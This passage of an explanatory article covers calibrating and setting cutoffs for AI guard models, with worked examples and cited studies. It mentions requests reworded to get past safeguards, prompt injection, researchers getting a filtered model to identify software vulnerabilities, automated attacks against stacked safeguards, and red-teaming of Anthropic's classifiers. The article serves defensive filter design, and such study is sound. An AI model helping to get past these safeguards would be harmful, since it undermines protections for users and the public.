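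Here nₘ is the number of examples in bin m, N is the total number of examples, accₘ is the share of the bin that the classifier labelled correctly, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 requests. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. The classifier is overconfident in both groups, since it is right less often than its confidence implies.

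A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.01 has an ECE of 0, because it labels everything safe with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time. But it can't separate a nurse's request from a poisoner's, because both get the same score.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the classifier's logits by a fixed number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. For a guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", with a difference of d between the two logits, the new score is:

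s(x) = σ(d / T)

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on examples held out from training.

In the example of the 100 requests, a T of 2.1 corrects the confidences almost perfectly. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.94. Dividing by 2.1 gives 1.40, and σ(1.40) is about 0.80, which matches the classifier's 80% accuracy in that bin. A confidence of 0.60 becomes about 0.55, which matches the accuracy in the other bin. The ECE falls from 0.11 to nearly 0.

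Like squaring, temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. At any other cutoff, the decisions can change. With a T of 4, a request that scored 0.98 now scores about 0.73, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.8 that used to stop it now lets it through. To stop the same requests, the operator would have to lower the cutoff from 0.8 to about 0.59.

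### Overconfident guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided the first broad evidence that guard models are overconfident. They tested nine openly available guard models on twelve benchmarks, using the probabilities of words such as "safe" and "unsafe" as scores. They left out commercial services because their scores are not simply probabilities.

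An expected calibration error above 10% is usually considered poor, and all nine models averaged more than that. On requests, the averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, MD-Judge had the lowest average, 11.4%. On one test set, most predictions by WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard had confidences between 90% and 100%.

Calibration error varies widely with the kind of text, which averages don't show. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An operator who interprets a threshold correctly for one kind of traffic could therefore misinterpret it for another. WildGuard did well at labelling requests that attackers had reworded to get past a model's safeguards, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

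Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to single words. When they gave Llama Guard only a space, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When they gave it only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 18.2%, even though the word alone isn't a request. They also paired requests with blank replies and had Llama Guard judge the replies. The average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after harmless requests but 29.0% after harmful ones, so its judgments of the replies depended partly on the requests.

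Temperature scaling helped less than the worked example might suggest. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on requests fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and MD-Judge's ECE on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias on an input without content and corrects its other scores for that bias. It needs no labelled examples and did better than temperature scaling on requests for most of the guard models, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

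### Error direction and error ranking

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four dedicated guard models. Each model had to decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks, roughly half of which were harmful.

Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless texts but missed 54% of the harmful ones. These results use the label each model output, which amounts to a cutoff of 0.5. An operator with access to the scores could change the balance between the two kinds of error by moving the cutoff.

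All six general-purpose models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scaling cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. Liu and colleagues found a far smaller improvement. The two studies tested different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, which had the same mix of benchmarks. An operator who wants meaningful probabilities should therefore probably fit the temperature on a sample of the filter's own traffic.

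OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models that Hu ranked, even though it missed more than half of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated overall, had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence.

A classifier's confidence can also help identify which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. To measure this, Hu ranked each model's decisions by confidence and calculated the error rate on the most confident half, as if human reviewers had taken over the rest. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all texts to 8.4% on the confident half. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, so many of that model's mistakes were among its most confident decisions. Temperature scaling can't improve these error rates because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

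Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, these stated values were better calibrated than the probabilities from the logits but worse at ranking errors. A model's stated confidence could therefore reflect its overall accuracy more closely while being less useful for finding its mistakes.

The four dedicated guard models wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless texts, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models, and they were better calibrated on average. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's developers trained it to catch only the four types of harm in its policy, and many of the harmful texts it missed were of other types.

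Hu's results depend partly on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 tests. On the moral scenarios from ETHICS, the share of acceptable scenarios that OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged rose from 3% to 73%.

The half-and-half mix of texts matters even more for an operator. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such a mix, there are four harmful requests for every harmless one among those that score 0.8. In real traffic with a base rate of 1%, there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the requests are otherwise similar, a score of 0.8 will then go to 4 harmful requests for every 99 harmless ones, so the chance that a request with this score is harmful is 4 in 103, or about 4%. The ranking is as good as it was on the benchmark, but the probabilities are wrong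 until someone adjusts them to the new base rate.

### What reasoning does to the scores

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts, while a version trained to reason flagged only 17% of them but missed more of the harmful ones. Chegini and colleagues at Apple found in October 2025 that such gains can disappear when an operator allows very few false refusals.

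They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify texts as safe or unsafe and tested it on nine sets of requests and replies, with and without reasoning. When the model reasoned, they read the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe" after it had finished.

At the default cutoff of 0.5, reasoning raised accuracy from about 77% to 81%. The model caught 76.9% of the harmful texts on average, but wrongly flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. The researchers then raised the cutoff until the false positive rate was low enough for a product with many legitimate users.

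| Highest false positive rate allowed | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught almost three times as many harmful texts without reasoning as with it. The difference was largest on replies to XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are often harmless. At the same 1% rate, the model caught 78.2% of the harmful replies without reasoning and none with reasoning, even though it caught 97.4% with reasoning at the default cutoff.

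This happened because reasoning moved the scores toward 0 and 1. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have moderate scores. With reasoning, nearly all scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong answers. Chegini and colleagues tracked the score during reasoning by stopping the model after each token and reading the logits. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Across the harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged, the average probability of "unsafe" rose steadily during the reasoning.

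With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged about 153 of every 1,000 harmless texts at the default cutoff. To reduce that to 10, an operator has to raise the cutoff above the scores of the other 143. Many of those scores are close to 1, as are the scores of most harmful texts, so the higher cutoff also lets most harmful texts through.

Extreme scores alone would not change recall at any given false positive rate. A temperature far below 1 would also push the scores to the extremes, but it would keep their order. Since recall did change, reasoning must have altered the order, moving some harmless texts above harmful ones.

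The effect also appeared in models other than the fine-tuned one. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B, a model built for reasoning, caught 8.1% of harmful texts with reasoning and 31.7% without it. The gap was small for some ordinary language models, such as Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, which caught 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Reasoning can also help when it produces few false positives. On a set of questions about COVID-19, where the task was to detect statements that the source material did not support, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%.

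With reasoning, stated confidence caught more harmful texts, but still fewer than scores from the logits. In a separate test of QwQ-32B at a 1% false positive rate, stated confidence caught 10.0% of harmful texts without reasoning, and scores from the logits caught 30.6%. With reasoning, the figures were 15.5% and 16.8%. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, but stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many texts tie. If 3% of harmless texts get the top rating, "unsafe" with 100% confidence, any cutoff that stops texts with that rating stops all of those harmless texts too, and the false positive rate can't be kept to 1% without letting everything through.

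Chegini and colleagues also told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On one set of requests, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate. But overall, the models still did better without reasoning.

A more promising remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a harmless request scores 0.55 without reasoning, a harmful one scores 0.85, and both score 0.99 with reasoning. Their averages, 0.77 and 0.92, still separate them. On the COVID-19 questions, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either method alone.

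The gains were smaller for harmful content. Chegini and colleagues tried averaging on five ordinary language models without fine-tuning. At a 1% false positive rate, averaging caught more harmful texts than scoring without reasoning for three of the models, by about one percentage point at most, and fewer for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest, it caught 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging did improve that model's accuracy at the default cutoff, from 80.5% without reasoning to 82.2%, but it requires running the model twice on every text.

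## Choosing the cutoff

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the nurse's question is harmful. If the filter refuses it, that is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_false, the cost of a false refusal. If the filter lets it through, that is a mistake with probability p, and the cost is C_miss. Refusing is the cheaper choice on average when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

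Adding p · C_false to both sides gives p · (C_miss + C_false) > C_false, so the filter should refuse when p is above

t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false refusal are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the cutoff is 0.1. If the operator of a swear-word filter thinks a false refusal is three times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 0.75.

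*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to set the cutoff for any kind of classifier. Elkan points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The cutoff depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, so neither harm has to be measured in absolute terms.

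Elkan's version of the formula uses differences in cost, so C_miss is how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse it. That difference may be very small if the sender can get the same answer elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had strict filters on cybersecurity requests, but in June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could identify the same ones. If so, Fable 5's answers added little to what an attacker could already do.

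The p in the rule is the probability in real traffic, so an operator whose classifier is calibrated on a benchmark first has to adjust for the real base rate. Elkan derived the adjustment, which assumes that nothing else about the requests changes and is easiest to calculate with odds. Suppose the operator wants to refuse at p = 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. If half the benchmark requests are harmful but only 1% of real ones are, the scores overstate the odds by a factor of 99. The operator should therefore refuse at benchmark odds of 99 to 9, which is a score of about 0.92. With a cutoff of 0.1, the operator would refuse requests with as little as about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

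Some classifiers rank well but give probabilities that are much too extreme. For these, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability.

### A budget for false refusals

Developers often choose the cutoff by setting a false positive budget, the share of legitimate requests the filter may refuse. They use the lowest cutoff that stays within the budget and accept whatever recall it produces. This rule doesn't require them to estimate probabilities or how bad each kind of error is. For example, with a budget of 0.1% and a sample of 10,000 ordinary requests, they set the cutoff at the tenth-highest score. Anthropic has used 0.1% as a target for its own classifiers.

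The method depends only on how requests are ranked, so it still works if the scores are squared or overconfident. Ordinary requests are also plentiful, and if harmful ones are very rare, the sample needs almost no labelling. Skipping the labelling would fail at the 3.4% base rate of harmful requests that OpenAI found in its traffic in 2022. The top 0.1% of the sample might then consist entirely of harmful requests, and the cutoff would be far too high.

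A filter can stay within its limit on false refusals and still miss most attacks, and an operator who tracks only false refusals would not notice. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers on prompt injection, text that tries to redirect an AI system from its instructions. One was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes. With false refusals limited to 1%, Jev caught 12.5% of the attacks, GPT-5.5 acting as a judge caught 8.4%, and two small Prompt Guard 2 classifiers caught about 1% each.

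### Two cutoffs on a million requests

Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its operator is considering two cutoffs.

| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 97 | 7 |
| Legitimate requests stopped | About 1,000 | About 10,000 | About 9,000 |
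| Precision | About 8% | About 1% | |

The lower cutoff catches 7 more harmful requests but adds about 9,000 false refusals, or about 1,290 for each extra harmful request caught. It is therefore worth using only if missing a harmful request is at least 1,290 times as bad as a false refusal. Many people would say this is true of requests for help with a biological weapon, but few would say so of requests for an insult.

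At the lower cutoff, most of the false refusals come from catching the last 7 harmful requests, while catching the first 90 caused relatively few. Averaging over all 97 makes the lower cutoff look much better, at about 103 false refusals for each harmful request stopped, which an operator might find acceptable.

The cost rule gives the same answer. About 9,000 requests score between the two cutoffs, and 7 of them, or about 0.08%, are harmful. If a miss is 1,290 times as bad as a false refusal, the rule puts the cutoff at 1/1,291, which is also about 0.08%. Requests near the top of that band are probably more dangerous than those near the bottom, so a cutoff between the two might be better than either.

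### The safety margin

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin and says that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier".

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find security vulnerabilities is ambiguous because defenders do that too. The classifiers block both kinds and, as a safety margin, also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful.

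Anthropic explains the margin without giving costs or probabilities, but it follows from the cost rule when the possible harm is very large.

| How many times as bad a miss is | Probability of harm at which to refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

In the top row, the filter refuses only requests that are probably harmful, so there is no margin. In every other row, it also refuses requests whose probability of harm is between the cutoff and 50%, and those requests are the margin. In the bottom row, it refuses even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

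Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A miss could therefore do more damage than with earlier models, and Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. It accepted the extra false refusals so it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It expected these refusals to frustrate users, and users did complain. Anthropic also values the margin as a defence against reworded requests.

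The number of people a margin affects depends on the classifier. A good classifier gives most legitimate requests a probability close to zero, so few of them fall inside even a wide margin. A poor one gives thousands of ordinary coding questions intermediate probabilities, so the same cutoff refuses far more of them.

### Costs that nobody can measure

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody can measure either cost. Both also vary from one request to the next. A false refusal might waste a minute of a student's time, or it might delay a nurse whose patient's liver is failing. A miss might do no harm because the sender was only curious. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank knows how much it could lose on each payment. His *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) announced methods, developed with B. Zadrozny, for estimating both the cost and the probability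 for each case. But these methods require past cases with known costs, and requests to a chat assistant don't come with a known cost.

But an operator who sets a cutoff has already chosen a ratio, even if no one wrote it down. Preferring the higher cutoff in the example means judging a miss to be less than about 1,290 times as bad as a false refusal. Once the ratio is stated, nurses, security researchers and the operator's own staff can argue about it. A rough estimate may also be enough, since people whose guesses fall between 5 and 50 would all prefer the higher cutoff.

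This reply works well for insults but much less well for catastrophes. Reasonable people could say that a missed request for help with a pathogen is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, or a million times, which would put the cutoff at 0.1% or 0.0001%. Probabilities that low are also hard to check, because labellers would have to read millions of requests to find out whether one in a million is harmful. A false positive budget avoids these estimates, which is probably much of its appeal, but the operator still has to choose its size.

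### The review band

A filter with a single cutoff has to allow or refuse each request immediately. With two cutoffs, it can instead allow requests that score below the lower one, refuse those above the upper one, and send those in the range between them, called the review band, to a further check.

Costs determine its edges too. Lan and colleagues use illustrative costs of 1 for a false positive, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If reviewers never made mistakes, refusing a request would cost 1 − p on average, answering it would cost 100p, and reviewing it would cost 0.5. Answering is cheapest when p is below 0.5%, refusing is cheapest when p is above 50%, and review is cheapest in between. In general:

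lower cutoff = C_review / C_miss

upper cutoff = 1 − C_review / C_false

The cost rule would refuse every request scoring above about 1% if there were no review, but adding review sends most of that range to a reviewer instead. The range sent to review shrinks as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears if a review costs as much as a false refusal.

SpamBayes, a free spam filter first released in 2002, already had a review band. It gave each email one score for spam and another for legitimate mail. If one score was high and the other low, the program sorted the email itself. If both were high or both were low, it marked the email "unsure" and left the decision to the user. This kept down both missed spam and legitimate mail marked as spam, but users had to go through the unsure emails.

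Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer can fail if the reviewer makes too many mistakes. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to review the prompt injection cases about which the cheaper classifiers were least certain. To reduce misses to 1%, they had to send it more than 91.8% of all texts, and the combined system still blocked between 40% and 46% of the harmless ones. They had set GPT-5.5's cutoff at about 0.05 to miss as few attacks as possible, and it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts among the calibration examples. It averaged almost four seconds per text, versus about a fifth of a second for Jev. Attacks made up 88% of the test set, so the share of ordinary traffic that would need review could be very different.

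### One cutoff or two for Jev

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) compared a single cutoff with a review band. They put Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, and used 970 prompts. These were 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, which contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts.

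With a single cutoff, Jev scored the prompt and the filter blocked it if the score was at least 0.50. With a review band, the filter sent prompts scoring below 0.30 straight to the model and refused those scoring 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply, and Jev scored the reply without seeing the prompt. The filter withheld the reply if that score was at least 0.50.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts that needed review |
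|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| One cutoff at 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| One cutoff at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| One cutoff at 0.90 | 6.5% | 1.6% | None |
| Cutoffs at 0.30 and 0.90, with review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |

With a single cutoff at 0.50, only 17 of 720 harmful prompts were answered, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. The review band reduced those refusals to 10, while the number of harmful prompts answered rose to 40. A single cutoff at 0.765 is a better trade than the review band, because it also refuses 10 safe prompts, answers fewer harmful ones, and needs no review.

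Reviewing the replies barely helped to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Jev blocked 7 of the 36 replies to harmful prompts that it reviewed and 6 of the 43 replies to safe ones. The review kept the question "What is suicide?" from being blocked, because the prompt scored 0.59 but the model's reply scored only 0.03. But a question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and the reply scored 0.80, so both versions of the filter blocked it.

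Cognetti and Krishnamachari then searched for better settings. With prompt cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.80 and a reply cutoff of 0.45, the band answered 3.9% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones, slightly better than the best single cutoff at that refusal rate. But they had chosen and measured these settings on the same prompts. When they chose settings on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the advantage disappeared. The band and the single cutoff both answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones, although their settings had kept refusals at or below 10% on the tuning prompts. The test portion contained about 100 safe prompts, so the excess over 10% is about four refusals and could easily be chance.

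Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.90 affected the two collections of harmful prompts very differently. The share of AdvBench prompts answered rose from 0.4% to only 1.0%, while the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered rose from 7.5% to 21%. Jev's scores averaged 0.98 for the AdvBench prompts and 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts, and a much larger share of the XSTest prompts scored between the two cutoffs. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the choice of cutoff hardly matters.

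The results have several limits. Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny by current standards, and its replies stopped at 120 tokens. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of 14 typical phrases, and counted everything else as an answer. One of the researchers read 40 of the answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. One of the three refusals recorded without a filter was actually a harmless answer. XSTest's safe questions are meant to fool a filter, so the 10.8% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

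A cutoff of 0.50 that works for one task can fail badly on another. Lan and colleagues found that Jev missed 64.9% of prompt injection attacks at that cutoff.

### Where current guard models operate

A guard model that outputs only a label has its operating point built in. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares the operating points of guard models from several companies, OpenAI's moderation service, and two general language models told to act as classifiers. Each judged the same 7,232 prompts, and Artificial Analysis converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe". It then plotted recall against specificity, the share of safe prompts let through (1 minus the false positive rate). Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more safe ones, and Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard model is best for every product. It recommends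 high recall for medical tools and child safety, and high specificity for social platforms and creative tools.

NVIDIA was a partner in the benchmark and has several guard models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes the instructions it gave each model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a list of risks NVIDIA drew up with Microsoft is also now part of Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, which rates AI models themselves on both harmful and legitimate requests.

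The main ranking averages F1 scores over three test sets, weighting each equally. One of them, ToxicChat, consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Another, XSTest, has only 450 prompts, 44% of them unsafe. An operator whose traffic resembles ToxicChat should therefore look at the ToxicChat result separately.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports tests of 14 guard models on 79,331 texts. The false positive rates below are calculated from its recall and precision figures.

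| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 6.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7.2% |

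Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider misses riskier than false refusals. Qwen3Guard ranks first if its middle label counts as unsafe, but would rank tenth if that label counted as safe. However, a filter that refused everything would top a ranking based on recall alone. With its middle label counted as safe, Qwen3Guard catches more harmful texts than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard and wrongly flags fewer safe ones. It is therefore the best of the four on this test for an operator who needs few false refusals.

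The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests. All the safe texts came from one collection of text snippets, and they counted as safe because Google's Perspective API scored them 0.5 or lower for toxicity and similar qualities. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be disagreements with Perspective. When Harsh and colleagues raised this labelling cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of texts labelled unsafe fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% even though its verdicts had not changed.

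### Letting software choose

Once an operator has labelled examples and stated the costs, a program can try every cutoff and keep the one with the lowest total cost. scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, includes a tool for this and demonstrates it on a loan-application problem from Elkan's paper. Elkan warns that the costs published with that loan data contradict each other, because they measure the bank's losses from different starting points. A program will still return a cutoff for contradictory costs, because it doesn't check whether they are consistent.

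When nobody states how bad each kind of error is, the measure that the program maximizes determines how the errors are weighed. In the Jev study, the cutoff with the best F1 score for detecting harmful prompts was 0.60. The best single cutoff was 0.74 under a measure that weighted harmful and safe prompts equally and counted the answering model's own refusals. An operator could pick either measure without noticing that the choice affects how many safe questions are refused.

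Moderation API, a company that sells content filters, offers a "Calibrate" button that recommends the cutoffs that agree most often with a team's past review decisions. This in effect treats a miss and a false refusal as equally bad. If the team reviews only texts that the filter has flagged, the recommendations also don't account for misses.

Software can tune other settings along with the cutoff. Abdulkadir used a program called Optuna to choose among 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings. It minimized a weighted sum in which successful malware requests and successful attacks on the model's safeguards had weights of 0.4 each, while harmful replies to harmless prompts and response time had weights of 0.1 each. Optuna found settings about as good as the best from a full search in roughly an eighth of the time. But it tried each combination on only 10 prompts per test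 set, so one prompt could change a rate by 10 percentage points. Abdulkadir also chose the weights, and different weights could have led Optuna to select different settings.

### When to reset the cutoff

A cutoff suits one classifier, one population of users and one answering model. If any of these changes, the same cutoff can produce a different operating point or stop being a sensible choice.

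After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When a classifier changes, an operator can score the same sample of ordinary requests with the old and new versions, then choose a new cutoff that blocks the same share of them as before. This keeps false refusals steady, but recall can still rise or fall.

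Users can change while the classifier stays the same. If a hospital group gives the assistant to 5,000 nurses, questions about lethal doses become more common, and the false positive rate rises. The base rate of harmful requests can change too. In the example of a million requests, suppose harmful ones increase from 100 to 1,000. Moving to the lower cutoff would then catch 70 more of them instead of 7, and each additional catch would come with about 130 false refusals instead of 1,290. An operator who was right to reject the lower cutoff before might now want it.

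The share of requests above the cutoff is easy to monitor, but a rise could mean more attackers or more legitimate users, such as nurses. Someone has to read a sample of the refused requests to find out which.

A new answering model changes how much harm a missed request can do. A more capable model may give more dangerous answers to harmful requests, which is a reason to lower the cutoff, as with Fable 5. If the new model refuses more harmful requests by itself, the filter prevents fewer harmful answers. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts in the Jev study. If another model answered only 5% of them, the same filter could prevent at most 5 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts, and it would still block the question about judo.

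## Combining classifiers

Moving a single classifier's cutoff can reduce misses only by increasing false refusals, and vice versa. A second classifier can reduce both, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Two filters with unrelated errors

Suppose two filters each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stop 1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are unrelated. The operator can refuse a request if either filter flags it, or only if both do.

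Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and refuse 1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. If either filter can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. A legitimate request has to pass both filters, and 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, do, so the combined false refusal rate is 1.99%, nearly the sum of the two separate rates. If both filters must agree to block a request, the false refusal rates multiply and the miss rates nearly add up.

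| | One filter | Either may block | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Legitimate requests stopped | 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% |

In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, blocking every request that either of two filters flags stops 9 more harmful requests than using one filter, but also about 9,900 more legitimate ones. That is about 1,100 false refusals for each additional harmful request blocked, so the second filter is worth adding only if missing a harmful request is at least 1,100 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one.

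### When the errors overlap

Real filters tend to miss some of the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that two filters both miss, when their miss rates are p₁ and p₂:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same requests. The table applies the formula to two filters that each miss 10 of every 100 harmful requests.

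| ρ | Missed by both, per 100 | Caught by the second filter, of the 10 the first misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

A second filter therefore helps as long as it catches anything the first one misses, but at a correlation of 0.6 it helps less than half as much as multiplying their miss rates suggests. False refusals can also overlap. If their correlation is 0.6 too, the two filters together would stop about 1.4% of legitimate requests, compared with 1.99% if false refusals were independent. An operator does worst with two filters that miss the same harmful requests but refuse different legitimate ones.

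Filters can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or because some requests are hard for any filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate these causes by testing seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, two linear probes and a filter for improbable wording. An automated attacker tried to get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard separately.

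The results of two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because the model complies with some requests more readily than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Among the pairs without the guard model, differences in how readily the model complied accounted for 71% of the association. These correlations are not quite the ρ in the formula, because the attacker wrote new text for each safeguard, while the formula assumes that both filters receive the same text.

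When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they would have expected from testing each safeguard separately. Where a safeguard had an adjustable cutoff, they had set it to block only 1% of a different collection of ordinary instructions. The guard model reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The next best safeguard reduced it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The guard model let through 19% of attacks of a second type.

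### Anthropic's first pair of classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers originally used two classifiers, either of which could block an exchange. In the 2025 version, an input classifier read the request and an output classifier read only the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier partly to stop requests that would make the reply unintelligible to the output classifier, so that each covered a weakness of the other.

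After every token, the output classifier gave a score estimating whether the complete reply would be harmful. The filter stopped the reply if a score passed the cutoff. This let users read the reply as the model wrote it, but the software around the classifier has to stop the reply immediately for this to work. During testing, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

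The system refused more than 95% of attacks kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's own chat traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The best-known result comes from an earlier prototype that refused far more requests. Outside testers, offered a reward for breaking it, spent more than 3,000 hours red teaming and found no method that worked on all ten test questions.

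### Reading the reply with the request

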